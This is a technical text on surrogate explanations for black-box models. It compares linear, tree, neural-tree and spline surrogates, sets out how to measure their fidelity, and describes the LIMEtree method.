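Lyu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Depth, Width, and Tree Size in Expressiveness*, prove a related limit for trees that output a class instead of a number. ("Expressiveness" is their term for what this text calls capacity.) On parity over d features, a tree with L leaves misclassifies at least (2^d − L)/2 of the 2^d combinations. With eight features and 128 leaves, this is 64 of 256, or a quarter. They also show that a chain of small trees, each taking the previous tree's output as an extra feature, can compute parity with far fewer parameters. For 20 features, the chain needs at most 400 parameters, while a single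 tree needs more than 500,000 even if it may be wrong on a quarter of inputs.

An image classifier is unlikely to compute parity over many features. Parity over two features, known as XOR, is more plausible. For example, a model might flag a form when exactly one of two linked boxes is ticked. A tree with four leaves can represent XOR exactly, but that tree is hard to find because the usual algorithm chooses one split at a time and neither feature reduces the error on its own. If the data has many other features, the algorithm will probably split on an irrelevant one.

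*Statistical-Computational Trade-offs for Recursive Adaptive Partitioning Estimators* (2024) gives a formal version of this result. If the function is the XOR of two of d features and the sample contains at most 2^(δ(d−1)/2 − 2) inputs, for some δ between 0 and 1, the expected error of any greedily grown tree is at least 1 − δ times the function's variance. With 41 features and 256 inputs, for example, the error is at least half the variance. A surrogate tree can therefore fit poorly even when a small, readable tree would fit exactly. Growing the tree until it has one leaf for every combination of feature values avoids this, but the tree is then no longer small.

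The next table compares the R² of the best linear model with that of the best depth-3 tree for the functions discussed so far, weighting all combinations equally.

| When the black box's output is high | Linear model | Best tree of depth 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Either of two segments is on | 0.67 | 1 |
| All of four segments are on | 0.27 | 0.47 |
| Exactly one of two segments is on | 0 | 1 |
| Many of eight segments are on (equal contributions) | 1 | 0.38 |
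| An even number of eight segments is on | 0 | 0 |

### Comparisons on real tables

A real black box is unlikely to match any of these functions exactly, so the choice also depends on experiments. In *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026) compared LIME's linear model, an ordinary regression tree and a neural decision tree (a tree converted into a small neural network) as surrogates on eight tabular datasets. The black box was always a neural network with four hidden layers. The table gives the average R² of each surrogate on altered rows around the explained cases.

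| Dataset | Linear model | Ordinary tree | Neural tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.527 | 0.686 | 0.785 |
| Iris | 0.554 | 0.777 | 0.860 |
| Wine | 0.321 | 0.395 | 0.518 |
| Digits | 0.243 | 0.440 | 0.577 |
| Forest cover | 0.362 | 0.556 | 0.632 |
| California house prices | 0.297 | 0.890 | 0.960 |
| Diabetes | 0.886 | 0.562 | 0.920 |
| Ames house prices | 0.865 | 0.506 | 0.713 |

The ordinary tree beat the linear model on six of the eight datasets, by a wide margin on the California data. But it did much worse on diabetes and on the Ames house prices, where the linear model also beat the neural tree. The Ames data have 80 variables, and a network trained on them may add up many modest contributions, a case in which trees do badly. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos did not test this explanation. Still, the results are good evidence against choosing a tree by default.

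Bouyahia and Kalogeratos call the choice of surrogate the most critical factor for high fidelity, but their comparison with other variants of LIME suggests that sampling can matter as much. GLIME, which keeps a linear surrogate but draws its sample closer to the input, scored 0.913 on the Ames data and 0.825 on the breast cancer data, better than the neural tree on both. Points close to the input may be easier to fit, so these scores are not strictly comparable. On the California data, GLIME scored only 0.465, so changing the sample did not make up for the linear model there.

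They also measured stability by repeating each explanation with new random samples and calculating the cosine similarity of the resulting feature weights, which is 1 if the weights always have the same proportions. On most datasets, all three surrogates scored above 0.95. On the digits data, which have 64 variables, the linear model scored 0.980, the ordinary tree 0.961 and the neural tree 0.816.

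Bouyahia and Kalogeratos argue that this drop reflects the neural tree's greater flexibility, and that more variation could increase the chance of finding a more faithful explanation. The second argument is weak, because a user who runs the method once gets only one of the possible explanations. But the linear model's stability isn't very useful here either, because the explanation it gives is nearly the same every time and describes the black box poorly, with an R² of 0.243.

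### Soft splits and readable rules

A neural tree is more faithful partly because its splits are soft. An ordinary split compares a feature x with a threshold α and sends the input entirely to one side, which can be written as −1 or +1. The neural tree replaces this with

tanh(γ(x − α))

which rises smoothly from −1 to +1 as x passes the threshold. The parameter γ sets how sharp the change is. An input near the threshold is therefore partly on both sides, and the output is a blend of several leaves' values.

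Bouyahia and Kalogeratos first fit an ordinary tree and convert it into a network with one unit for each split and one for each leaf. They then adjust the thresholds and leaf values together by gradient descent to bring the network's outputs closer to the black box's. Blending also lets one prediction draw on several leaves, which may be why the neural tree did much better than the ordinary tree on diabetes.

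They say that the explanation remains readable because a user can still follow a path from the top of the tree to a leaf and read off the rule. The rule is readable, but its fidelity is doubtful. They set γ to 1 in their experiments. For a feature that runs from 0 to 1, with a threshold of 0.5, the soft split then ranges only from about −0.46 to +0.46 before tuning. No value of the feature would put the input fully on one side, so the rule "if x is above 0.5, the output is this leaf's value" would not hold even for the surrogate.

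Their own illustration supports this concern. On two features of the wine data, softening the splits of a fitted tree without further tuning produced irregular regions that no longer matched the black box. Tuning restored the fit by changing how the leaves were blended, but the rule omits this blending. The R² of 0.960 on the California data therefore applies to the whole network, and a rule taken from one of its paths may be much less accurate. The experiments did not measure the accuracy of such rules.

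### Piecewise-linear surrogates

Another way to add capacity is to let a linear model's slope change. Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2025), in *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, propose HF-LIME, whose surrogate is a spline made of hinge functions. A hinge such as max(0, sugar − 40) is zero up to 40 g of sugar and then rises by one for every extra gram. With a coefficient of −0.01, this hinge would lower the probability of "healthy" by one percentage point for each gram above 40. The fitting algorithm chooses where the slope changes and can multiply hinges to represent interactions.

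Such a product fits the three-segment example exactly:

g = 0.9 − 0.8 · max(0, 1 − z₁) · max(0, 1 − z₂)

The product is 1 if both segments are off and 0 otherwise. Without products, a spline would have no advantage over a linear model here, because a straight line can already fit any effect of a feature that takes only the values 0 and 1.

Much as GLIME does, HF-LIME draws nearby points directly, taking them from a ball around the input. Shrestha and colleagues compared it with LIME and with LEMON, an earlier method that samples in the same way but keeps a linear surrogate. They used five tabular datasets, three types of black box and six kernel widths, and measured each surrogate's root mean squared error on 50,000 points near the input.

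On average, LEMON's error was 47% lower than LIME's, and HF-LIME's was 65% lower. LEMON and HF-LIME differ only in the surrogate, so better sampling accounts for most of HF-LIME's improvement over LIME. The spline then reduces the remaining error by 32%.

At LIME's default width, the spline helped more when the black box was a random forest than when it was a neural network. With the random forest, it reduced LEMON's error by between 27% and 48%. With the neural network, it reduced the error by less than 10% on three of the five datasets and by 26% on the wine data, but raised it from 0.228 to 0.287 on breast cancer. Shrestha and colleagues describe HF-LIME's error as consistently the lowest, but their figures do not fully support this.

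They also describe the spline as about as interpretable as a linear model, but their experiments measure only error. The explanation HF-LIME returns is less faithful than the spline. To get one number for each feature, HF-LIME adds the coefficients of all the hinges that involve the feature, including any that are zero at the explained input. For a food with 20 g of sugar, the number for sugar would include the coefficient of the hinge that starts at 40 g, although that hinge contributes nothing to the prediction. Showing the user the hinges would avoid this but make the explanation longer.

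### The size of the region

The user can also shrink the region that the surrogate covers instead of giving it more capacity. *Understanding surrogate explanations* (Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues, 2021) describes a trade-off between complexity, fidelity and coverage, meaning the size of the region that the surrogate is supposed to describe. In a smaller region, a surrogate of the same complexity can be more faithful, or a simpler one equally faithful, but the explanation then applies to fewer inputs.

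They demonstrated this with neural networks trained on artificial data with two features. They drew spheres of different sizes around one input, sampled 2,000 points from each, and fitted a logistic regression to the network's classifications. The regression's accuracy rose as the sphere shrank. The coefficient of one feature also changed from positive to negative, so the explanation for a large region contradicted the one for a small region. Mardaoui and Garreau found a similar reversal in text, where LIME's coefficient for the word "came" was negative at a kernel width of about 0.1 and positive above 0.2.

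Poyiadzi and colleagues repeated the experiment with trees. Trees with no depth limit remained faithful at every sphere size and became simpler as the sphere shrank. The choice between a linear model and a tree therefore depends on the region being explained. If the black box changes smoothly, a linear model may be enough very close to the input, but a wider region may require a deep tree.

They advise fitting surrogates over a range of sizes and showing the user how the fit and the coefficients change. To separate real changes from sampling noise, they fitted 500 surrogates at each size, each on a new sample of 200 points. The user can then judge much better how far to trust a coefficient, but this requires many more calls to the black box than a single explanation does.

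The three-segment example shows that an explanation can stop being useful when its coverage is too narrow. If the neighbourhood contains only the original image and the three copies with one segment hidden, the black box outputs 0.9 every time. A surrogate that always outputs 0.9 is exact, and it correctly implies that hiding any single segment makes no difference. But it does not show that the black box is responding to the dogs. Finding that out requires copies with both dogs hidden. Over that wider neighbourhood, the linear model is no longer exact, but the tree with three leaves is.

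## Measuring fidelity

The same surrogate can have many different fidelity scores, depending on which inputs the tester uses, how much weight each input gets, which formula measures the error, whether the surrogate was fitted to the same inputs, and whether the tester compares probabilities or predicted classes. Researchers have not agreed on how to make these choices. In *Unifying VXAI*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) found 362 publications that introduce or use measures for evaluating explanations. They sorted the measures, which cover much more than fidelity, into 41 groups.

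### Squared error, R² and label agreement

The most direct measure is the weighted mean squared error:

WMSE = Σ wᵢ(fᵢ − gᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ

Here fᵢ and gᵢ are the outputs of the black box and the surrogate for test input i, and wᵢ is that input's weight. *Addressing Explainability of Generative AI using SMILE* (2026) applies LIME-style surrogates to text generators and image editors. It uses this measure, a version of it with absolute differences, and R².

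The average squared error does not show how the errors are spread across rows. In the three-segment example, the linear surrogate has a squared error of 0.04 because it is off by 0.2 on every row. A surrogate that was exact on seven of the eight rows and off by 0.57 on the other would have the same score.

R² also depends on how much the black box's outputs vary across the test inputs. Refitting the linear surrogate under LIME's default weights lowers its squared error from 0.04 to 0.024, but its R² drops from 0.67 to 0.34 because the error of a constant prediction falls by a larger proportion, from 0.12 to 0.036. If the outputs do not vary at all, R² is undefined.

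For classifiers, some researchers compare only the predicted classes. *Evaluating Explainability in Machine Learning Predictions through Explainer-Agnostic Metrics* (2023) gives the formula

agreement = (1/n) Σ 1[class from fᵢ = class from gᵢ]

where the bracket counts 1 if the two classes match and 0 otherwise. Suppose any output above 0.5 counts as "dog". The linear surrogate then agrees with the black box on all eight rows, although none of its outputs is right. A surrogate that always outputs 0.7 agrees on six of the eight, because most of the rows are "dog" anyway. Label agreement is enough for someone who only wants to know which decision the black box would make. It cannot support a statement about how much a segment raises the probability.

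### Fitted and fresh inputs

A surrogate can do well on the inputs used to fit it and badly on others. For example, a constant 0.9 fitted to only the original image and the three copies with one segment hidden has no error on those four rows. On all eight rows, its squared error is 0.16 and its R² is −0.33, so it does worse than a constant 0.7.

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) write in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* that, to their knowledge, implementations of LIME do not hold back altered inputs for testing, so a surrogate could overfit a small sample. *Coverage-Validity-Aware Algorithmic Recourse* (2023) avoids this problem by measuring label agreement on a separate sample.

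A sparse linear surrogate fitted to a large sample seems to be about as accurate on new inputs as on the ones it was fitted to. Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) fitted surrogates with five coefficients to 5,000 altered inputs and tested them on new ones. Across 16 datasets, the average error changed by at most 0.005. This result does not carry over to a tree with hundreds of leaves, which has many more values to fit. Testing on new inputs from the same neighbourhood also cannot show that the neighbourhood was a poor choice.

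### Agreement at the explained input

Fidelity measurements should include a separate error for the explained input, because the user asked about that prediction. In the running example, the linear surrogate's error there is 0.2, or about 0.06 under LIME's default weights. A user of the LIME package can calculate this error by subtracting the surrogate's output for the original input from the black box's.

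Koriche, Lagniez and Tran require the miss to be zero. Their anchoring condition is

w · x = f(x)

where x lists the features of the explained input and w lists the surrogate's coefficients, including the intercept. The contributions then add up to the prediction. In their example, a loan rate of 8% breaks down into −3 percentage points for a low debt ratio and +11 for a short credit history.

Anchoring has a cost elsewhere in the neighbourhood. The best linear surrogate that uses segments 1 and 2 and outputs exactly 0.9 for the original image is

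g = 0.9 − 0.27(1 − z₁) − 0.27(1 − z₂)

It is off by 0.27 whenever at least one dog is hidden. The table compares it with other surrogates, weighting all eight rows equally.

| Surrogate | Squared error | R² | Label agreement | Miss at the original image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 0.7 | 0.12 | 0 | 75% | 0.2 |
| Constant 0.9 | 0.16 | −0.33 | 75% | 0 |
| Linear | 0.04 | 0.67 | 100% | 0.2 |
| Linear, anchored | 0.053 | 0.56 | 100% | 0 |
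| Tree with one split | 0.08 | 0.33 | 75% | 0 |
| Tree with three leaves | 0 | 1 | 100% | 0 |

Anchoring can also distort the coefficients. Letting the anchored surrogate also use segment 3 lowers its squared error slightly, to 0.05, but gives that segment a coefficient of −0.1 even though it has no effect on the black box. Anchoring is also of little use by itself, since the constant 0.9 satisfies it without explaining anything.

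To see how often LIME misses the explained prediction, Koriche and colleagues trained neural networks on 16 tabular datasets, half for classification and half for regression. They explained ten predictions per dataset, 160 in all. The networks' outputs ranged from −1 to 1, and each altered input had about a quarter of its features flipped. They compared LIME with an exact solver, which looks for the lowest-error anchored surrogate with at most five non-zero coefficients, and with a faster approximate method. They also tested MAPLE, which fits a linear surrogate to samples weighted by how often they share a leaf with the explained input in a random forest.

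In all 160 tasks, LIME's output differed from the prediction it was explaining. The average difference ranged from 0.026 on one dataset to 0.783 on another, and in seven of the 80 classification tasks it was more than 1, which is half the distance between the two classes. MAPLE's output differed from the prediction in 84% of the tasks. It matched the predictions throughout only on a dataset of medical charges, where it gave a constant output with about ten times the error of the other methods.

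Even so, LIME's average error was often lower than the exact solver's. On the Adult census data, for example, it was 0.144 against 0.152 (squared errors divided by four). When the solver runs to completion, no anchored surrogate with five coefficients of ordinary size can have a lower error, so LIME can only beat it by missing the explained prediction. Consistent with this, LIME's relative advantage had a correlation of 0.92 with the size of its miss. LIME's error was higher than the solver's in 56 of the 160 tasks.

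LIME does have an advantage when fidelity is averaged over the neighbourhood, but its coefficients do not add up to the prediction the user asked about. The gap is probably larger in the classification tasks than it would be in ordinary use, because the networks in those tasks output only −1 or 1, which five coefficients can rarely add up to. LIME normally works with probabilities.

Koriche and colleagues also measured relevance error, which is how much the black box's output differs from the original prediction on altered inputs where the surrogate's output stays the same. They proved that an anchored surrogate with a low fidelity error also has a limited relevance error. LIME's relevance error was higher than the exact solver's on 15 of the 16 datasets, typically by a factor of 1.3. On the four datasets where they varied the sample size, more data did not help LIME, and the anchored methods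 did better with 100 altered inputs than LIME did with 100,000.

### Fidelity near the input and across the neighbourhood

An error of zero at the explained input does not guarantee small errors close to it, and a good average over the neighbourhood doesn't either. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, measures both with a score borrowed from weather forecasting, where a forecast counts as skilful only if it beats a simple alternative:

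TMS = 1 − D(g, f) / D(r, f)

D(g, f) is the mean squared difference between the surrogate and the black box on the test inputs. D(r, f) is the same quantity for a reference predictor r, which the tester must specify. The score has the same interpretation as R², and equals it if r is the black box's mean output on the test inputs.

The choice of reference depends on the question. In the running example, to check whether the linear surrogate improves on assuming that nothing ever changes, the reference is a constant prediction of 0.9. The surrogate's skill against that reference is 1 − 0.04/0.16 = 0.75.

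For probabilities, the squared difference can also be read as a difference in expected Brier score. The Brier score is the squared difference between a forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 0 or 1. If events happened exactly as often as the black box predicts, the surrogate's expected score would be worse than the black box's by (g − f)². With f = 0.9 and g = 0.7, for example, the expected scores are 0.09 for the black box and 0.13 for the surrogate, a difference of 0.04.

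Burger tested the score on a neural network trained to separate two interlocking half-moons of points. The 50 explained points lay near the decision boundary, where the network's probability was between 0.49 and 0.51. For each one, Burger fitted a logistic regression to 3,000 randomly displaced copies of the point and tested it on another 4,500. The reference was the network's mean output on the 3,000 copies used for fitting.

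| Distance from the explained point | Share of test points | Squared error | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 0.3 | 4.3% | 0.109 | 0.26 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 17.4% | 0.084 | 0.58 |
| 0.7 or more | 78.3% | 0.044 | 0.79 |
| All distances | 100% | 0.054 | 0.74 |

Close to the explained point, the squared error was twice the overall figure, and at the explained points the surrogate's probability was off by 0.19 on average. The overall score is an accurate average, but more than three quarters of the test points lie at least 0.7 from the explained point, where the surrogate does best. The skill of 0.26 is measured against the mean of the whole neighbourhood. The mean of the nearest points alone would predict those points at least as well, so R² there would be no higher than 0.26.

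The experiment's design makes a large gap likely. The displacements had a standard deviation of 1 in each direction, while the two half-moons together are only about three units wide, so each "local" surrogate had to cover much of the dataset. The surrogates also weighted distant and near points equally, whereas LIME gives near points more weight. The size of the gap will therefore differ in other settings, but checking for one only requires a second average over the nearest test points.

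In the experiment, fitting the surrogate to the network's class decisions rather than its probabilities barely changed the errors. However, scoring it against the class decisions instead of the probabilities raised the error near the explained point from 0.109 to 0.203.

### Testing on real records

In another experiment, Burger used real records as test inputs. The black box was a random forest of 100 trees trained on six features of the Adult census data. Burger split the data in ten different ways and explained 25 records from each split, 250 in all. For each record, Burger used LIME's fitting procedure to fit several surrogates, each to 1,500 records drawn in a different way, and tested them on the 50 held-out real records most similar to the one being explained. In the table, "Top feature changed" means that the largest coefficient belonged to a different feature than in the first row.

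| Records used for fitting | Squared error | Miss at the explained record | Top feature changed | Fitting records flagged as unusual | Outputs outside 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar real records | 0.0064 | 0.043 | – | 4.2% | 3.6% |
| A second draw of these | 0.0064 | 0.044 | 8.0% | 4.2% | 3.6% |
| The first draw with every column shuffled | 0.0066 | 0.034 | 20.4% | 4.8% | 3.8% |
| LIME's own sampler | 0.0172 | 0.089 | 90.0% | 35.9% | 18.1% |

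Shuffling only the numerical columns or only the categorical ones gave similar errors. The error with LIME's own sampler was higher in all ten splits. This does not show that LIME's sampler is worse for every purpose, because the test records were similar real ones, which favours surrogates fitted to similar real records, and LIME's sampler also covers a wider area. Burger also turned off LIME's division of numbers into ranges, so the last row does not represent LIME's default treatment of tables. Burger did not calculate the skill score here, so it is hard to say whether a squared error of 0.0172 is good or bad for this forest.

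The first three rows have almost identical squared errors, yet shuffling the columns changed the most important feature in a fifth of the explanations, and drawing a new sample alone changed it in 8%. Two surrogates can therefore be equally faithful but rank different features as most important, and we cannot tell from their fidelity scores which ranking to believe.

The last two columns are separate checks. Burger flagged a record as unusual if it lay far from its nearest real neighbours, using a threshold that about 10% of real records also exceed. LIME's samples exceeded that threshold 3.6 times as often as real records did. A related check counts impossible records, whose share Burger calls probability leakage. Adding random noise to each of a different set of five Adult features produced impossible values in 73% of records, mostly negative capital gains or losses. Most people have neither,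 so noise makes each value negative half the time and at least one of them negative three-quarters of the time.

Preserving the correlations between features did not reduce this figure, but it did reduce the share of records with unusual combinations. For the radius and perimeter of tumour cells in a breast cancer dataset, which are almost perfectly correlated, that share fell from 66% to 12%. A sampler can also produce many unusual records but few impossible ones. In the experiment with six features, 35.9% of the records from LIME's sampler were unusual and only 0.2% were impossible.

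The final column counts surrogate outputs that cannot be probabilities, like the 1.1 in the running example. Clipping these outputs to between 0 and 1 would reduce the error in that example from 0.2 to 0.1, but the coefficients would then no longer add up to the surrogate's output.

### Why no explainer wins every test

Han and colleagues show that eight popular explainers, including LIME, all approximate the black box with a linear model and differ only in the neighbourhood and the loss. They also prove what they call a no-free-lunch theorem. However well a surrogate from a family G fits the black box f on one neighbourhood, its worst loss on some other neighbourhood is at least d(f, G), the smallest worst-case loss over all possible inputs that any surrogate in G can achieve.

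By the definition of d(f, G), every surrogate in the family has a loss at least that large on some input, and any neighbourhood containing this input suffices for the proof. In the running example, this bound can be worked out by hand. For any linear surrogate, the output with both dogs visible plus the output with both hidden equals the sum of the two outputs with one dog visible. For the black box, these sums are 1.0 and 1.8. The surrogate's four errors must account for the difference of 0.8, so at least one of them is 0.2 or more. The linear surrogate's worst error of 0.2 is therefore the smallest possible, and a linear surrogate that is exact near the original image must be wrong by at least 0.2 elsewhere.

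The theorem does not rule out a surrogate that is good wherever the user cares, because the bad neighbourhood may be far from the explained input. It also rules nothing out when the family contains the black box itself, since d(f, G) is then zero. A family of trees deep enough to represent every on/off combination does contain the black box, as long as the test is limited to those combinations.

Researchers can strongly influence which explainer scores best by choosing the test, as one of their experiments shows. They explained 100 predictions by a neural network trained on life expectancy data, then altered the features that each explainer had ranked as least important. If an explainer is good, altering those features should barely change the prediction. When they set the features to zero, LIME and four other explainers did best. When they added random noise instead, two explainers based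 on the network's gradients did best.

### How far an explanation holds

A user can fix the tolerable error and find how large the neighbourhood can be, instead of fixing the neighbourhood and measuring the error. In *Trust Regions for Explanations via Black-Box Probabilistic Certification*, Dhurandhar, Haldar and colleagues (2024) define fidelity at a single input as 1 − |f − g| and look for the largest cube, centred on the explained input, in which fidelity never falls below a chosen threshold.

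Their method only needs to query the black box. It samples points in a cube and, if none falls below the threshold, tries a cube twice as wide. If one does, it tries a width between the last success and the failure. The guarantee comes from a simple calculation. If a share p of the cube's points are below the threshold, the probability that Q random queries miss all of them is

(1 − p)^Q ≤ e^(−pQ)

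If the share of bad points, p, is 1%, 1,000 queries miss all of them less than once in 20,000 attempts. If only one point in 100,000 is bad, they miss all of them 99% of the time. The user does not know p, and Dhurandhar and colleagues estimate it from the sampled points, so the certificate is least reliable when failures are rare and concentrated. Two refined versions of the method search more closely around selected points, and one focuses on those with the lowest fidelity. This helps when there are thousands of features.

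The correct half-width for an artificial function with ten features was 0.1. With 10,000 queries per cube, the three versions returned average half-widths between 0.1 and 0.117. With only ten queries per cube, the half-widths ranged from 0.037 to 0.142. A half-width of 0.142 is too large, because the certified region then includes points where the explanation fails.

They also compared LIME with SHAP, an explainer whose contributions add up to the prediction by design. SHAP was usually exact at the explained input, but LIME's explanations usually held over a larger region. For one applicant for home-equity credit, LIME's fidelity at the applicant's own record was 0.87, above the threshold of 0.75, and it stayed above the threshold farther from that record than SHAP's did. For another applicant, LIME's fidelity was below the threshold at the applicant's own record, so LIME had no valid region,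 while SHAP had one.

The running example has the same pattern. The linear surrogate's fidelity is 0.8 for all eight combinations, so it meets a threshold of 0.75 on all of them but never meets 0.85. The one-split tree matches the model exactly on the original image, but its fidelity falls to 0.6 when only segment 1 is hidden. It therefore fails both thresholds once the region includes every copy with one hidden segment. Anchoring matters if the user wants to account for one prediction, and reach matters if they want to anticipate others.

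### Checking explanations from outside

All of these tests require free access to query the black box. Applicants rejected by a bank usually lack that access, and the bank may have reasons to give them explanations that make it look good. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) ask what such people could establish by pooling their data. Their auditor sees a random sample of cases, with the black box's decision and an explanation for each. An explanation consists of a region and a simple classifier that is supposed to match the black box within it. The auditor wants to estimate how many explanations disagree with the black box on more than a tolerable share of their region.

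Checking one applicant's explanation is difficult because it requires other applicants who fall in the same region. If the smallest region contains a share λ of the population, the number of cases needed is roughly proportional to 1/λ. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg give a method that succeeds with about that many cases and prove that, for some black boxes and explainers, no method can succeed with far fewer. If a region contains one applicant in a million, the auditor needs a million cases on average to find one other person in it.

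Regions can be far smaller than that. In one of their examples, the data lie on three nested spheres, and the black box assigns the middle sphere to one class and the inner and outer spheres to the other. For a point on the outer sphere, any linear explanation either is wrong on at least a sixth of its region or covers a region containing at most 3^(1−d) of the data, where d is the number of features. With 20 features, that is less than one case in a billion. Image explanations are even harder to check this way, because the neighbourhood consists of photographs with blacked-out segments, almost none of which anyone would submit to the classifier.

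The result applies to auditors who cannot choose the inputs. An auditor who can query the black box at will can create as many altered copies as the test needs, so Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that auditing requires a third party with more access. Even with that access, they consider a low error necessary but not sufficient for trusting an explanation.

An explanation can be uninformative even to someone who trusts the explainer completely. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, call an explanation informative if it narrows down how the model could behave on other inputs, beyond what the prediction already implies. They prove that a model's gradient at one point is uninformative if the user knows only that the model is differentiable, because such a function can do anything a short distance away. The gradient becomes informative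 if the user also knows limits on how steep and curved the function is. SHAP's explanations of decision trees likewise become informative only with a limit on the trees' depth.

Günther and colleagues suggest supplying such facts along with the explanation. Fidelity measured on stated inputs is also such a fact, though a more limited one because it applies only to those inputs. With on/off features, the test can sometimes include every combination, so the tester does not need to assume anything about untested ones.

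### What a fidelity report should state

- The test inputs, including what replaces a hidden feature, and their weights.
- Whether the test inputs are new to the surrogate or cover every on/off combination.
- Whether the figures compare probabilities or classes and, for classes, how common each class is.
- The squared error together with R² or a skill score, and the reference used.
- The miss at the explained input, the error close to it and the largest error found.
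- The share of altered inputs that are impossible or unusual, and of surrogate outputs outside the valid range.
- How much the explanation changes when someone fits it again to a new sample.

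## Building a tree that matches the black box exactly

A photograph with eight segments has only 256 versions with different segments switched on or off, so a user can run the black box on all of them and look for a surrogate that reproduces every output. A linear model can do this only if the black box adds up a separate contribution from each segment, whereas a deep enough regression tree can always do it.

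LIMEtree, a method by Kacper Sokol and Peter Flach, uses trees in this way. They posted the first manuscript of *LIMETREE* in May 2020 and published the journal version in February 2025. The method has three variants:

- The depth-limited tree grows only until its error falls to a tolerance that the user sets.
- The overwritten tree is a depth-limited tree in which the user has replaced each leaf's value with an output of the black box.
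- The complete tree grows until every on/off combination has a leaf of its own.

### One tree for several classes

LIME explains one class at a time. To find out why a network calls a picture "golden retriever" and not "Labrador retriever", the user has to fit a surrogate for each breed and compare them. One surrogate isn't enough, because a class with a probability of 0.4 may be the most likely of many or less likely than another at 0.6. A surrogate fitted to the predicted classes rather than their probabilities would show which class is most likely but not by how much. Sokol and Flach point out that a prediction of 0.49 against 0.48 would look the same as one of 0.98.

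LIMEtree fits a single regression tree to the probabilities of all the classes the user asks about. Each leaf holds one average probability per class, and within a leaf these averages are all taken over the same altered inputs.

Suppose that the black box in the running example also outputs the probability of "other", which is 1 minus the probability of "dog". If each class gets its own one-split tree, the "dog" tree may split on segment 1 and the "other" tree on segment 2, because both splits reduce the error equally. For the picture with only segment 2 hidden, the "dog" tree then outputs 0.9 and the "other" tree 0.5, a total of 1.4. A single tree for both classes that splits on segment 1 outputs 0.9 and 0.1 for this picture, and 0.5 and 0.5 when segment 1 is hidden, so its outputs always add up to 1.

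Sokol and Flach warn that the numbers in a leaf may add up to more than 1 and need rescaling. This can't happen if the leaf stores averages, because the black box's probabilities for the explained classes add up to at most 1 for each altered input, and so do their averages over the same set of inputs. Separate trees for each class can have this problem because they average over different sets of inputs.

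Linear surrogates can also be consistent in this sense if they use the same altered inputs and features for every class and no penalty. In the running example, the linear surrogate for "other" is 0.7 − 0.4z₁ − 0.4z₂, and adding the one for "dog" gives 1 for every picture. But for the untouched picture the two outputs are −0.1 and 1.1, neither of which is a probability. The sum can differ from 1 when LIME picks different features for each class.

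Sokol and Flach illustrate the advantage of a shared tree with a photograph of a dog and a tennis ball, cut into eight segments. The Inception v3 network gives "tennis ball" a probability of 99.28%, "golden retriever" 0.67% and "Labrador retriever" 0.04%. LIME's explanations of both breeds give the segment with the ball a large negative coefficient and the segment with the dog's face a large positive one. The explanations differ in that segment 1 raises the probability of "golden retriever" and segment 2 lowers that of "Labrador retriever". It is hard to tell from these explanations how the network chooses between the breeds.

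A tree with two levels of splits is easier to use here. It first tests whether the segment with the ball is visible. If it is, "tennis ball" is the most likely class. If the ball is hidden, the tree tests the segment with the face. "Labrador retriever" is most likely when the face is hidden, and "golden retriever" is most likely, by a small margin, when the face is visible.

### Growing the tree until the error is small enough

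The second manuscript of *LIMETREE* sets out the procedure for a depth-limited tree:

1. List all 2^d on/off combinations, or draw a sample if there are too many.
2. Make the altered input for each combination, and record the black box's probabilities for the chosen classes.
3. Weight each combination by its closeness to the original, as in LIME.
4. Fit a regression tree of depth 1 to the probabilities of all the chosen classes together.
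5. Calculate the loss. If it is above the tolerance ε, fit a new tree with one more level, and continue until the loss is low enough or the depth reaches d.

In the journal version, the tree gains splits one at a time instead of whole levels. The loss is the same in both:

L = (1 / Σ ω) · Σ ω · s · Σ_c (f_c − g_c)²

The sums over ω cover the on/off combinations, and ω is a combination's weight. The inner sum covers the chosen classes, and f_c and g_c are the outputs of the black box and the tree for class c. The factor s is 1 for a single class, which gives the weighted mean squared error, and ½ for two or more classes. The inner sum is at most 2, reached when the black box and the tree each give a probability of 1 to a different class, so halving it keeps the loss between 0 and 1.

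In the running example, the errors for "other" are as large as those for "dog", so the loss of the tree with one split is ½ × (0.08 + 0.08) = 0.08.

Sokol and Flach measure the complexity of a tree in one of two ways:

Ω = depth / d  or  Ω = number of leaves / 2^d

The one-split tree has a complexity of 1/3 when measured by depth and 1/4 when measured by leaves. The measures differ more for lopsided trees. A tree that tests four segments in turn, and stops as soon as one is off, has the maximum depth of 4 but only five of the 16 possible leaves. Sokol and Flach suggest measuring depth if people will look at the tree or read rules from it, and counting leaves if the tree is lopsided.

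LIME fixes the number of features and lets the error vary, whereas LIMEtree fixes the tolerable error and deepens the tree until it is met. In the running example, one split is enough for a tolerance of 0.1, while a tolerance of 0.05 requires a second level, which reduces the error to zero. The tolerance limits only the average error, so a tree can meet it and still have large errors on particular inputs. The one-split tree, for example, is off by 0.4 on half of the rows.

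Querying every combination also removes sampling noise. With eight segments and 5,000 random copies, LIME would send each combination to the black box about 20 times on average, and the repeats would add no information. With more segments, a random sample misses some combinations, and the explanation can change from run to run. Fixing the random seed would produce the same explanation each time, but Sokol and Flach call this an illusion of stability.

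### Overwriting the leaves

A leaf of a depth-limited tree often covers several combinations and holds the black box's average output for them, a value the black box may never produce. In the tree for the tennis ball photograph, the leaf for "ball hidden, face visible" gives the two breeds almost equal probabilities. But when Sokol and Flach hid only the ball, the network gave "golden retriever" a probability of 97%.

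An overwritten tree replaces such averages with real outputs. For each leaf t, the user finds the representative input, which is the input that reaches the leaf with the fewest features switched off. (*LIMETREE* uses the term "minimal data point".) In symbols, it is

z′_t = argmax Σ z′ᵢ, over all combinations z′ that reach leaf t

Each leaf has exactly one representative input, which the user can find without a search. The splits on the path to the leaf determine whether some features are on or off, and the user leaves the rest on. The user then runs the black box on this input and overwrites the leaf's values with the resulting probabilities. This takes at most one more query per leaf, and none if the user has already queried every combination.

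Sokol and Flach overwrite only the leaves, because nodes higher up often share a representative input. For example, every node on the path where all the tests come out "on" has the untouched picture as its representative input, so those nodes would all get the same values.

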